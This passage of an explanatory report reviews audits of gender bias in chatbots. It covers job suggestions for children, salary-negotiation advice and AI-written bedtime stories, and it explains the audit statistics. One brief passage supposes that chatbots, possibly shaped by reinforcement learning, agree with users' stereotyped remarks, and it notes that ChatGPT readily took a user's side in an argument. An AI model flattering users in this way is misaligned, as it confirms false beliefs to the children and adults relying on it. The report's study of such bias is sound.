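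A pair can look stereotyped by chance, so the researchers subtracted the percentage of pairs that went against the stereotype from the percentage that fitted it. In the twins' table, that would be 14.4% minus 8.4%, or 6%. In the real data, pairs that went against the stereotype were only about a tenth as common as pairs that fitted it, so most of the stereotyping was not due to chance. People who rated a sample of the pairs agreed with GPT-4o about the direction of gender stereotypes roughly 90% of the time.

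The net rate was below 0.1% for random chats. It was highest for requests to write a story, exceeding 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. Every other model stayed below 1% on every task. The answers were equally accurate and clear for female and male names. GPT-4o rated the answer to the female name as using simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference, but people often disagreed with its ratings.

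One example from the study is close to a careers question. A user asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. How often ChatGPT chose each meaning depended on the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference disappeared. A name can affect the answer when a request is ambiguous, and a trivial change in wording can hide the effect, so an audit needs many different prompts as well as many repetitions.

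The rate of 0.1% is reassuring about chatbots in general but is weak evidence about career advice. Gender has little bearing on most of what people ask, such as how to fix a piece of code, and these requests pull the average down. When Born, Curhan and Bowles tested only advice on job offers, they found clear differences in current models. The rating rules also told GPT-4o to ignore minor differences, such as the same content in a different order, but order can matter in a list of jobs. If engineer came last on Ida's list and first on her brother's, the pair could still count as free of stereotypes.

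Gender differences in individual answers can also cancel out in an average. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, took about 870 questions on jobs, education, money and health from forums such as Reddit and Quora, added the asker's gender, and compared how much information women and men got. Within each subject there was no significant difference overall, but on most individual questions one gender got a noticeably better answer. They argue that this is still a concern because a user typically asks one question and doesn't get the average. That is true, but random variation would also produce differences that cancel out, and only asking each question many times can distinguish it from a consistent gender difference.

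### What OpenAI has measured since

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary of the study, said that the method had become part of the company's standard tests. The version in its 2026 safety reports is smaller and harder, with just over 600 prompts that OpenAI picked because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had shown a lot of bias on them. The user gives a name in the first message and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". The company divides the result by ten to estimate bias in ordinary use.

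OpenAI's April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 gives scores of 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.00997 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5, where lower is better. It describes GPT-5.5 as on par with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of the other two, so there is no clear progress across these four models. OpenAI repeated the test on GPT-5.6 in July but published the result only as a chart.

If the scores are proportions, they come to about 1%, or ten times the 2024 rate for random chats. That doesn't mean the models got worse, because the prompts are different and dividing by ten is only a rough correction. The test also uses only requests that GPT-4o-mini handled poorly, so it could miss a bias in newer models that GPT-4o-mini didn't have.

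None of these tests is about children. In August 2026 OpenAI published its first dedicated tests of how its models treat users under 18. The GPT-6 Astra report covers six subjects for this age group: self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, emotional reliance, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. These subjects are more urgent than biased job suggestions, but a model can pass the tests on all six while steering girls and boys towards different work.

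*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that companies offering AI products should disclose how they personalise answers. Outside researchers would need this information to test memory properly. OpenAI published the instructions that let them imitate Custom Instructions, but in 2024 outside researchers couldn't fully reproduce Memory. OpenAI's own researchers had found about twice as much stereotyping with Memory as with Custom Instructions.

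### Three failures with different remedies

People use "gender bias" for at least three things a chatbot might do to the twins.

| Failure | Example | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers by gender | Ida gets nurse where her brother gets engineer | Change only the gender cue and compare | Stop the cue from affecting the answer |
| A male default for everyone | Both twins read about engineers who are always "he" | Compare the answers with an outside standard | Change the default |
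| Agreement with a stereotype | The brother says nursing is for girls, and the chatbot agrees | Send it stereotyped remarks and read the replies | Correct the belief while still helping the child |

A matched-prompt audit detects only differences between the answers given to male and female users. A chatbot that makes every engineer a man, whatever the user's gender, passes. Similarly, in the invented profiles, GPT-4o-mini made 99.8% of the men and 100% of the women liberals, treating the sexes almost identically but getting both very wrong. To detect this kind of error, researchers could compare the answers with employment figures or with an even split between women and men, but these can be far apart. A chatbot that made one mechanical engineer in nine a woman would match employment figures, but a girl reading its stories would still meet eight men for every woman.

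The audit also misses the effect of a chatbot agreeing with its users, though for a different reason. A chatbot might give the same reply to any child who says that nursing is for girls, but boys may be more likely to say it, so the unequal effect would come from what the children type. ChatGPT readily took Wössner's side in an argument about language, which suggests that a chatbot could easily agree with a child in this way. Reinforcement learning might even encourage such agreement if the people who rate answers prefer to be told they are right.

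A chatbot does nothing wrong merely by supporting a stereotypical wish. A girl who wants to be a nurse should get help becoming one, and a chatbot that kept bringing up engineering would be annoying and a little insulting. The chatbot fails when it accepts a false reason, such as that boys can't be nurses or that girls don't enjoy machines.

Fixing one failure can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Prabhune and colleagues suggest writing an answer for a woman and one for a man and merging them, which in their tests gave more information than either version 78% of the time. This would put nurse and engineer on both twins' lists, but if the engineer is a man in both versions of a story, he will still be a man in the merged one. A developer might instead have the chatbot recommend engineering to girls more often, to offset what they have heard elsewhere. Ida would then see more engineering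 than she does now, but her brother would get a different list because he is a boy, unless someone did the same for him with nursing.

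## What chatbots advise girls and boys about jobs

The audit closest to Ida's question is *Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the early paper on science education and gender stereotypes. It tested the free version of ChatGPT from 2023, which ran on a model called GPT-3.5. A team in Denmark repeatedly sent ChatGPT the same message, which gave a child's first name and age and asked for a list of ten things the child could become. The name was the only clue to the child's sex, except in Hindi, where the grammar was also a clue.

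### One job in ten

The researchers chose ten popular girls' names and ten popular boys' names for each age (Ida was one of the Danish names). For each name, they asked for eight lists of ten jobs, each in a new chat, and counted the STEM jobs in each list. That made 80 lists for each sex at each age, and 1,120 in all. The effect sizes in the last column are derived from the paper's test statistics.

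| Language | Ages | Lists | Boys' lead in STEM jobs (d) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| English | 10 and 15 | 320 | 1.04 |
| Danish | 10 and 15 | 320 | 0.68 |
| Catalan | 12 and 16 | 320 | 0.90 |
| Hindi | 16 | 160 | 1.19 |

The paper describes the lead as 10% in most cases, which probably means one job in a list of ten. In a small trial run, John's lists averaged 3.6 STEM jobs, 50% more than Anna's 2.4.

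These effects are large. If Ida and her twin brother had each asked once in English, the chance that his list had more STEM jobs than hers would have been about three in four, ignoring ties. A family that compared a few lists might well have noticed the difference.

In English and Danish, ChatGPT also suggested more STEM jobs to 15-year-olds than to 10-year-olds, mostly because it suggested more technology jobs. In Catalan, the number of STEM suggestions rose between the ages of 12 and 16 for boys and fell for girls. Children of both sexes got fewer STEM suggestions in Danish, Catalan and Hindi than in English.

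### What was on the lists

ChatGPT suggested science jobs to girls. It told Lily, aged 10, that she could be an astronaut, environmental scientist, engineer, teacher, vet or chef, and that she could be anything she set her mind to. The difference between girls and boys was in how often it suggested particular jobs.

The paper prints one extreme pair of job lists, both for 15-year-olds. Aiden's list included software developer, robotics engineer, data scientist and ethical hacker, and the researchers counted 7.5 of its ten jobs as STEM (a suggestion that covered two fields scored half a point). Isabella's list included scientist and tech entrepreneur, but also writer, environmental activist and social worker, and scored 1.5. Most pairs differed much less.

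Researchers can miss gender bias when they group jobs broadly. In the English lists for 10-year-olds, ChatGPT suggested being a specialist doctor about equally often to girls (24 times) and boys (25.5). But it steered girls towards treating children, with paediatrician making up 13 of their 24 suggestions and only 3 of the boys'.

The pattern also varied between languages. In Hindi, ChatGPT suggested teaching more to girls and finance more to boys. Education often came first on the girls' lists and engineering on the boys'. But in Hindi it also suggested becoming a doctor more often to girls than to boys, while in Danish it suggested most health jobs about equally often to both. An audit in English therefore can't establish what ChatGPT will suggest to children who use other languages.

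The size of the STEM gap depends partly on how the researchers sorted the jobs. They put vets under animal care and doctors under health, so neither counted as STEM. ChatGPT suggested animal care much more often to girls, so counting vets as STEM, as the study in North East England did, would have narrowed the gap among younger children. The Danish team also left out astronauts, but this mattered less. Every English list for a 10-year-old included astronaut, so counting it would not have changed the gap at that age.

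The researchers sorted the answers by hand, and the wording of a job title could change how it was counted. "Game developer" counted fully as technology, while "game designer" counted only half. Because ChatGPT often greeted the child by name, the researchers could often see whether a borderline answer was for a girl or a boy. Knowing this could have added a little to the gap, but it is unlikely to have produced one this large in four languages.

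The differences in narrower categories are less certain. The researchers ran statistical tests on the total number of STEM jobs but described the results for their 20 or so other categories without testing them. With that many comparisons, about one would pass the usual significance test by chance even if ChatGPT ignored names.

The paper also asks whether ChatGPT might be "the better of two bad options", because parents have biases of their own. It cites OECD research in which parents were more likely to expect a STEM career for a son than for a daughter with the same mathematics results. The researchers answer that people are better at spotting bias in other people than in a large AI model. That is a reasonable point about how easy bias is to correct, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT or parents are more biased. Lily's list included an engineer, and the paper doesn't compare the list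 with what her parents would have suggested.

### Plan International's test

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but in October 2026 Plan International published a test of a newer version, ChatGPT 5.3. The chatbot suggested jobs such as nurse and childcare worker to girls, and doctor and firefighter to boys. Demokraatti reported that it also encouraged boys to ask for higher pay than it encouraged girls to ask for.

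The testers used a private browser window so earlier conversations could not influence the answers. This makes the experiment cleaner but less like ordinary use, because a teenager's account may hold months of saved details about them.

Most nurses are women and most firefighters are men, but medicine is much more evenly split, at least in the United States. If ChatGPT regularly suggests that boys become doctors and girls become nurses, its advice exaggerates how much men and women who work in hospitals differ in status and pay.

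It is unclear how much more often ChatGPT suggests nursing to girls than to boys, because Demokraatti's report gives no number of prompts, percentages or exact wording. ChatGPT might have suggested nursing to nearly every girl, or to a few girls and slightly fewer boys. The report also includes no reply from OpenAI. The 2023 version of ChatGPT suggested nursing only slightly more often to English-speaking girls than to boys, but the two tests asked different questions, so they don't show that ChatGPT has become worse.

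Plan International also looked at subjects other than jobs. ChatGPT sometimes warned girls about eating disorders but never boys, and on questions about weight it more often recommended walking and dancing to girls and strength training to boys. *La IA aconseja música a las chicas y deporte a los chicos* (Europa Press, 2026), apparently about the same research, reports that ChatGPT recommended music to girls and sport to boys in reply to the same question. *Un nuevo informe revela sesgos de género en la IA* (Sisó, 2026) adds that Plan International found gaps in how ChatGPT protects teenagers. Because the answers differed by gender on several subjects, the job suggestions are less likely to be a fluke of one question, though testers can pick out the most striking contrasts from a large set of answers.

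The organisation also surveyed about a hundred young people on four continents. They were mostly positive about AI, particularly for homework, but their opinions don't show how often AI gives girls and boys different jobs, which the test didn't establish either.

A second report, *AI amplifies gender bias for young women* (2026), covers people aged 16 to 25. The communications consultancy LLYC, which published it for International Women's Day, analysed 9,600 recommendations from five models and concluded that AI steers young women towards the social sciences.

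### A worked audit

The same audit counts can sound mild or alarming, depending on how they are reported. In an invented example, a researcher sends a chatbot Ida's question 200 times as a girl and 200 times as a boy, and notes which jobs appear anywhere on each list.

| Job | Girl's lists with the job | Boy's lists with the job | Girl's rate minus boy's (points) | Share of mentions on the girl's lists (%) |
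|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Engineer | 90 | 120 | −15 | 43 |
| Vet | 150 | 140 | +5 | 52 |
| Nurse | 16 | 4 | +6 | 80 |

Engineer appears on 45% of the girl's lists (90 ÷ 200) and 60% of the boy's (120 ÷ 200), a gap of 15 percentage points. Answers vary from one try to the next, so the researcher needs a margin of error. The standard error of the gap is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where p is the share of a child's lists that include engineer and n is the number of lists. Here that is √(0.45 × 0.55/200 + 0.60 × 0.40/200), or about 0.049, which is 4.9 percentage points. Doubling it gives a margin of about 10 points either way, so the real gap is probably between 5 and 25 points.

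The same formula gives a margin of about 4 points for nurse and 9 for vet. So the nursing gap is probably real, but the vet gap could easily be due to chance.

A percentage of mentions makes a rare job look more important than it is. Girls received 80% of the nursing suggestions, but 92% of their lists don't mention nursing. A newspaper could correctly report the 80% figure, and readers would probably imagine a chatbot that tells most girls to be nurses. The gap in engineering looks much smaller, with 43% of the mentions going to girls, but it affects more lists. Engineering appears on 30 fewer lists for girls than for boys, while nursing appears on only 12 more.

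Researchers also use odds ratios, which again make nursing look like the bigger problem. The odds that the chatbot suggests engineer are 90 to 110 for the girl and 120 to 80 for the boy, so her odds are 0.55 times his. The odds that it suggests nurse are 16 to 184 for the girl and 4 to 196 for the boy, so hers are 4.3 times his.

### What adults hear about pay

Much more detailed figures exist for adults, but they cover pay and working conditions rather than the choice of an occupation. Pay is still part of what makes a job attractive. If a chatbot quoted Ida a lower salary for engineering than it quoted her brother, expectancy-value theory would predict that she'd find engineering less worthwhile.

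The technology news site TNW (2025) reported on an audit of salary advice in which ChatGPT suggested that a woman ask for $280,000 and that a man with the same details ask for $400,000. One pair of answers proves little, but the researchers also compared whole fields and found the largest gaps in law and medicine, followed by business administration and engineering. In the social sciences, women and men got nearly the same advice. If that pattern extends to teenagers' questions, girls would be advised to ask for less than boys, with the largest gaps in some of the best-paid professions.

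The negotiation study by Born and colleagues is the largest of these audits, with 86,000 queries in two experiments. The first experiment used 6,000 queries, each written as if from a candidate aged 35 or 45 who worked as a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant. The candidate stated their gender and asked for advice, in wording the researchers based on questions from real professionals. Men got higher salary recommendations for every combination of age and job, by an average of $2,408.

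If two people's starting salaries differed by that amount and both got a 3% raise every year, the gap would add up to about $115,000 over 30 years. But that assumes both employers pay exactly what the chatbot recommended.

The advice on what else to negotiate also differed. Advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support, while advice to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement. These are percentages of mentions, like the nursing figure in the worked example, so they don't mean that four in five women were told about childcare. Mentions of common benefits, such as pensions and health insurance, were split almost evenly between women and men.

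In the second experiment, only first names and pronouns indicated the candidate's gender. The researchers sent 20,000 queries to each of four models, asking them to recommend a salary and rank 25 employment terms by priority. All four models recommended higher salaries for men, but the size of the gap varied widely.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic, had a gap of $15,915, about ten times the $1,594 gap of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The average gap was $5,820 across all four models, but only about $2,500 without Claude Sonnet 4.6. Born and colleagues sensibly put more weight on the consistent direction of the gap than on its average size, which depends heavily on which models a researcher includes. The choice of chatbot could still matter a great deal to a user.

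The largest difference was in remote work, which models ranked higher for women than for men, with an odds ratio of 2.32. If a model put remote work above a certain rank for half of the men, it would do so for about 70% of the women. Parental leave showed a similar gap (2.26), although the candidates had said nothing about having or wanting children. Models ranked company shares and help with relocation higher for men.

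The models gave this advice without any information about the candidate's family or wishes, which a good adviser would have asked about. Some women would welcome the advice, and a defender of the models could argue that it is useful personalisation because women value flexibility more on average. But a woman without children who wants to be rich gets worse advice than a man with the same goal.

The study has limits even as an audit of adults. All the names were stereotypically White, the candidates were experienced managers and consultants, and each of the four companies has since released newer models. Still, the problem seems to extend beyond negotiation. El Mostrador's *La IA refleja estereotipos de género al hacer currículos* (2026) describes research that found gender differences in the CVs AI wrote, the scores it gave candidates and the salaries it recommended. The differences in CVs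 could affect a school leaver who has a chatbot write her first one, before she has a job to negotiate over.

### Why the audits disagree

Some audits find no clear bias. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta found no significant overall difference in how much information women and men got in answers to real questions, and OpenAI's researchers found harmful stereotypes in fewer than one in a thousand pairs of ordinary chats. These results don't contradict those of the other audits, because the audits differ in almost every way.

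| Audit | Gender cue | Form of answer | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation of Large Language Models* | Child's name | List of ten jobs | Number of STEM jobs |
| Born and colleagues, first experiment | Stated gender | Open advice | Salary and terms mentioned |
| Born and colleagues, second experiment | Name and pronouns | Salary and a ranking of 25 terms | Salary and order of terms |
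| Prabhune and colleagues | Stated gender | Open answer | Amount of information |

An audit's results depend most on what the researchers compare. If a chatbot gave every girl a page of good advice on becoming a nurse and every boy a page on becoming an engineer, an audit of the amount of information could find no difference, because both pages can contain the same amount. OpenAI's test looked for stereotypes directly but ignored the order of a list, so it could have missed a difference like the one at the top of the Hindi lists.

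Results also depend on whether a chatbot gives open advice or ranks a fixed list. In open advice it can leave a topic out, but in a ranking it must place every item. When Born and colleagues used open questions, 68% of the mentions of mental health support and wellness programmes were in advice to women. When the models had to rank a fixed list, wellness programmes were the only one of the 25 terms with no significant gender difference. Similarly, a chatbot that seldom mentions engineering to girls might still rank it highly if the researcher put it on the list, so an audit of job advice could find a gender difference with one format and not the other.

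Stated gender had a stronger effect than names in the invented political profiles, but in the negotiation study, the average salary gap was larger with names ($5,820) than with stated gender ($2,408). The two experiments also used different tasks and models, so comparing them can't show which cue is stronger. To find out, a researcher would have to change only the cue.

The amount of other information in the question may matter even more. Born and colleagues deliberately told the models little about the candidates, so the models had a lot of freedom in what to advise. The Danish team's question gave just as little detail. When the team tried adding a favourite subject, such as mathematics, all ten suggestions were mathematical, and adding a hobby had a similar effect. The team left out such details because the resulting lists were so specific that they were hard to compare.

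This is good news for a child like Ida, who lists her interests, because a chatbot that knows them may rely less on her sex. But among the jobs that fit those interests, it could still suggest maths teacher to Ida and data scientist to her brother. Counting STEM jobs would miss that difference if both jobs counted as STEM. Stereotyped answers may do the most harm to children who ask "what could I be?" because they don't know what they like.

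Newer models could also be less biased than older ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate of harmful stereotypes in OpenAI's comparison, so the Danish results probably overstate the problem in later versions of ChatGPT. But the negotiation study found salary gaps in all four of its more recent models. A developer may have removed the bias from children's job lists but not from salary advice, or the other way round. The Danish paper includes its English, Danish and Catalan prompts, all its names and its sorting rules, so anyone could repeat the test on a new model.

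### Products made for teenagers

The job audits above tested general chatbots or the models behind them, so their results don't necessarily apply to ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced in August 2026.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, a project of the American children's media organisation Common Sense Media, rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Its testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the product's launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, as OpenAI had promised, but parents got no alerts when the testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen linked accounts.

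An audit of job advice on the same scale would be feasible. With 2,000 questions from girls' accounts and 2,000 from boys', it would usually detect a gap of five percentage points in how often the chatbot's answers mentioned engineer or nurse.

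## The stories chatbots write for children

A child can hear hundreds of AI-written stories without ever asking a chatbot about jobs. A parent may request the stories for a child who is too young to type. Google's Gemini Storybook, for example, turns a prompt into a ten-page illustrated story. According to Gottfredson's timetable, children of bedtime-story age have barely begun to rule out jobs, so stories can reach them years before career advice does.

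Gender stereotypes can be harder for a parent to spot in a story than in a list of suggested jobs. A story about a lost lamb doesn't recommend a job, but its hero may still be a brave "he" or a gentle "she". When OpenAI's researchers compared answers to users with female and male names, they found the most harmful stereotypes in stories.

### The same request for a daughter and a son

Suppose the twins' father asks a chatbot for a bedtime story for his daughter and another for his son, without saying what either child likes. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Once Upon a Bias* that changing only the child's gender should not systematically restrict what the characters can do or be. To test whether it does, they asked 16 models for stories of 100 to 200 words.

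Each request named a storyteller, such as a mother, an uncle or a teacher, and the family's country of origin. The researchers sent every combination of 12 storytellers and 35 countries to each of 16 models, five times for a daughter and five times for a son, for a total of 67,200 requests. They kept 62,873 stories after removing refusals, failures and fragments.

They then used published dictionaries to count agency words, which express drive and independence, and communion words, which express warmth and care for others. The table gives the number of each per 1,000 words of story. The last column allows for differences in model, country and storyteller.

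| Kind of word | Stories for daughters | Stories for sons | Difference for sons (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5 |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7 |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9 |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0 |
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4 |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7 |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4 |

The researchers' basic measure is the log-rate ratio, the natural logarithm of the sons' rate divided by the daughters' rate. It is zero if the rates are equal and positive if the words are more common in sons' stories. Taking the logarithm makes opposite differences the same size, so the measure is +0.69 if the sons' rate is double the daughters' and −0.69 if it is half. It is ln(34.88 ÷ 32.14), or 0.082, for agency and ln(46.00 ÷ 49.33), or −0.070, for communion.

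The second measure, recipient stereotype alignment, is the first of these numbers minus the second, or 0.082 − (−0.070) = 0.152. As an ordinary ratio, this is e^0.152, or about 1.16, so the ratio of agency words to communion words is about 16% higher in stories for sons than in stories for daughters. The rates in the table give the same result, with 65.2 agency words for every 100 communion words in daughters' stories and 75.8 in sons' stories.

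Models can get a positive score on the alignment measure for different reasons. GPT-4.1 got one because it used fewer communion words for sons than for daughters, with about the same number of agency words. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, got one because it used more agency words for sons, with about the same number of communion words.

The difference in a single story is tiny. At 150 words a story, a son would hear one more agency word than a daughter every two or three nights, and one fewer communion word every two nights. Over a year of nightly stories, he would hear about 150 more agency words and 180 fewer communion words, out of some 55,000 words. Communion words are more common than agency words in stories for both sons and daughters, so boys still hear plenty about kindness.

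The direction of the difference is consistent. The alignment score was positive for all 15 models that produced enough usable stories, and clearly different from zero for 14 of them. It was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose agency-to-communion ratio was about 49% higher in stories for sons than in stories for daughters. That model also had the largest salary gap in the negotiation audit by Born and colleagues. When the models were combined, stories for sons had more agency words and fewer communion words than stories for daughters, for every storyteller and every country.

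The storyteller's sex made little difference to agency and communion, but it affected words about sociability. Sons' stories had about 11% fewer of these words than daughters' stories when the storyteller was a woman, and about 18% fewer when the storyteller was a man.

### Few of the stories mention work

The last row of the table shows that AI used twice as many career words in stories for boys as in stories for girls, but this is based on only 320 career words in the whole collection, about one for every 200 stories. Three of the models, including GPT-4.1, used none.

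The career dictionary had only eight words, so it must have missed many references to work. When people read 100 of the stories in pairs, they rated the emphasis on work in 13 of the 50 pairs, while the dictionary found only two career words. The study therefore provides very little evidence about which jobs appear in bedtime stories, or who does them. It measures how stories describe people and events. Those descriptions might influence a child's idea of what she could do, but they don't show that a girl hears about fewer engineers.

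### What human readers noticed

Muthukumarana and colleagues used a dictionary to count words about all the characters together, so a story in which a bold wolf chases a timid girl could score well on agency. The child who hears the story also isn't always its hero.

To check the word counts, three people compared 50 pairs of stories, each with one for a daughter and one for a son. They judged which story in each pair put more emphasis on agency (qualities such as initiative) and which put more on communion (qualities such as kindness). The raters mostly agreed. Their judgements of communion matched the word counts fairly well (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match). For agency the correlation was only 0.25, and the true correlation could easily be zero.

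The evidence that the stories differ in warmth is stronger than the evidence that the heroes of boys' stories take more initiative. All three raters were aged 18 to 25 and had engineering backgrounds, so other readers, such as parents, might judge the stories differently. An AI judge wouldn't solve this problem, because GPT-6 Astra's ratings of the same pairs agreed only weakly with the human ones.

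### A search for the cause inside the model

As a language model processes a request, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. In one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, Muthukumarana and colleagues could tell from these numbers whether the request was for a daughter or a son at least 99.75% of the time. This accuracy isn't surprising, since the request states the child's gender.

To test whether this signal causes the difference in the stories, they swapped the model's internal numbers at the end of a daughter request with those at the end of a son request. As a control, they made random changes of the same size. If the signal at that point controlled the stories, the swap should have changed the agency and communion words more than the random changes did. They tried this at three depths in the model, and none of the 12 comparisons showed a reliable effect.

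Although the swap failed, the child's gender does affect the stories. Without any swapping, this model used more agency words and fewer communion words for sons than for daughters. The researchers changed the numbers at only one position in the request, so the model could still use the word for the child's gender earlier in the text. For now, the experiment doesn't show developers anything they could turn off in the model to make the stories equal.

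### Hair, dragons and kitchens

An earlier study, *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), examined how heroes are described in 5,531 English bedtime stories from three models. Descriptions of the hero's appearance were 55% more common when the parent asked for a story for a girl. But only about 13% of all descriptions concerned appearance, so the rise may be from roughly 10% of descriptions to 15%.

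The descriptions most typical of girls' stories included "hair", "gentle" and "imaginative", while those for boys included "adventurous", "hero" and "brave". In the stories as a whole, "flower" and "garden" were more typical for daughters, and "wisdom" and "dragon" for sons. These differences were tendencies, and many girls' stories did not mention flowers.

Rooein and colleagues also trained a program to predict from a story whether the parent had asked for a daughter, a son or simply a child, after removing giveaway words such as "girl". It was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 33.4% for always choosing the most common answer. When the parent had given an ethnicity, the program predicted it correctly from six options 85.2% of the time. The models adapted their stories much more noticeably to a family's ethnicity than to a child's gender.

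*BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to eight languages, with about 350,000 stories from three open models. The two larger models used words for communal traits more often in girls' stories in every language. One of them, Qwen-3-8B, also put more forests and rivers in boys' stories and more kitchens and gardens in girls'. It described the heroes of boys' stories as wise or clever more often, especially in Arabic and Russian. These stories were for six-year-olds, about the age when the stereotype about brilliance appears.

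As with ChatGPT's job lists, results in English don't necessarily carry over to other languages. Qwen-3-8B's stories showed a similar pattern in most languages. But the pattern in Llama-3.1-8B's English stories had little in common with the pattern in several other languages, and was sometimes closer to the opposite. Only about half of the stories requested in Swahili were recognisably in Swahili, so families who speak it may struggle to get a story in their language at all.

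The third and smallest model showed almost no gender difference. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its limited vocabulary, which made all its stories generic. A model can therefore do well on a bias measure because its stories are generic.

### The missing female animals

Parents may ask for a story about a bear without mentioning their child, leaving the model to call the bear "he", "she" or "it". In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six models the start of a story in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a shop, and had them continue it for up to three sentences. They varied the animal and the place, collected 23,800 stories, and classified the animals by the pronouns used for them.

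The animal was female in only 513 of the stories (2.2%) and male in 9,673 (40.6%). In the rest, the model wrote "it" or repeated a phrase like "the bear". The table compares the models with 1,327 people who completed nearly the same story. The last column is calculated from the study's figures.

| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun (%) | Male (%) | Female (%) | Males per female |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
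| OLMo 3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 37 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 36 |
| People | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 3 |

More than half of the female animals were cats. The models wrote 3,400 stories about each animal, but made the dog female in just 19 and the bear female in 8. GPT-5.1 made far more of its animals male than the older GPT-4o did, so newer models aren't always more balanced.

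Finkley and colleagues argue that models avoid gender to seem fair, and that this nearly erases female characters. The fairest comparison with people uses only stories set at a river, the only setting in the people's stories. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female and 31.6% were male. The female share was about four-fifths lower than in the people's stories, while the male share was only a fifth lower. Neutral wording had mostly replaced the female animals.

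But neutrality can't be the whole explanation. OLMo 3 used neutral wording the most and had the most even balance of males and females of any model, while GPT-5.1 used it the least and had one of the least even. It is also uncertain whether companies deliberately train their models to be neutral here. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh calls this a hypothesis and says of the models that "we can only poke at them from the outside".

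AI stories also favour male characters more heavily than the books a family might read instead. *'Virtually Absent'* (Nield, 2026) reports that male animals appeared about twice as often as female ones in 300 popular children's books. Stories from the six models had 19 males for every female. Some of that difference may be because the test stories were very short, and a ten-page story has more room for a second character.

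This study isn't direct evidence about careers, because a story about a bear going to the river doesn't show anyone at work. It still matters if, as social learning theory holds, children learn what people like them can do by watching characters like themselves. In that case, Ida would have very few animal heroines to learn from, while her brother would have plenty of heroes.

### Women as doctors, but few men as nurses

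When a story is about a person with a job, the imbalance often goes the other way. *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories* (Spillner, 2024) reports on 2,102 stories by GPT-3.5 about a day in the life of someone in one of 66 occupations. People associate half of those occupations with women and half with men, but about 66% of the main characters were women.

Women were the main characters in 97% of the stories about doctors, far above their share of real doctors. Astronauts, lawyers and research scientists were also mostly women. Pilots, bankers and professors were about evenly split. But carpenters and butchers were still mostly men, and every main character was a woman in nearly all the jobs people associate with women, such as nursing.

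Spillner suggests that people who rated answers during the model's training may have corrected the best-known stereotypes, such as the male doctor, and missed others. Nobody seems to have made the same correction for men. A girl who asks for a story about a doctor will probably get a female doctor, but a boy who asks for one about a nurse probably won't get a male nurse. The stories Spillner analysed weren't specifically for children, but Spillner also asked for some children's stories and noticed a similar bias, without analysing it.

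*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found the same excess of women in ten newer models. Each model wrote 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations. Across the models, at least 80% of the main characters were women in 35 occupations and men in only five.

The stereotypes still showed in how the jobs ranked by gender. Suppose that women make up 100% of the nurses, 80% of the lawyers and 30% of the carpenters in a model's stories. The stories have more female lawyers and carpenters than real life, but a child could still learn that nursing is the most feminine of the three jobs and carpentry the most masculine. When Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations by the share of men in the stories, the order matched people's stereotypes more closely than the actual workforce.

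They also tested GPT-2 XL, an older model that did not have the later training developers now use to improve answers. Men made up 82% of the main characters in its stories. This supports Spillner's explanation, but the older model differs from the newer ones in many other ways.

Not every study finds a large excess of women. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) covers 25 occupational groups and reports an overall difference between women and men of only about 2%. Where one sex was over-represented, it was usually women.

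Models write many female doctors but few female bears. Finkley and colleagues studied animal stories partly because they expected developers to have worked on stories about doctors and flight attendants, which critics had tested, but not on these. Their results fit that idea. If it is right, fixing the examples that researchers publicise will leave bias in the stories nobody has checked.

### Why short bias tests are not enough

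Developers often test for bias with short, artificial questions. In one common test, a model has to identify who "she" is in the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients." A model that relies on stereotypes will tend to choose the secretary. The test is easy to run and has a right answer, but it doesn't resemble what children ask chatbots for.

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked whether such tests predict bias in bedtime stories. Using seven models and 40 occupations, they asked for stories about a child who grows up to have each job, as well as descriptions of imaginary customers and short texts for people learning English. They measured bias in three ways, including how far the mix of male and female characters was from an even split.

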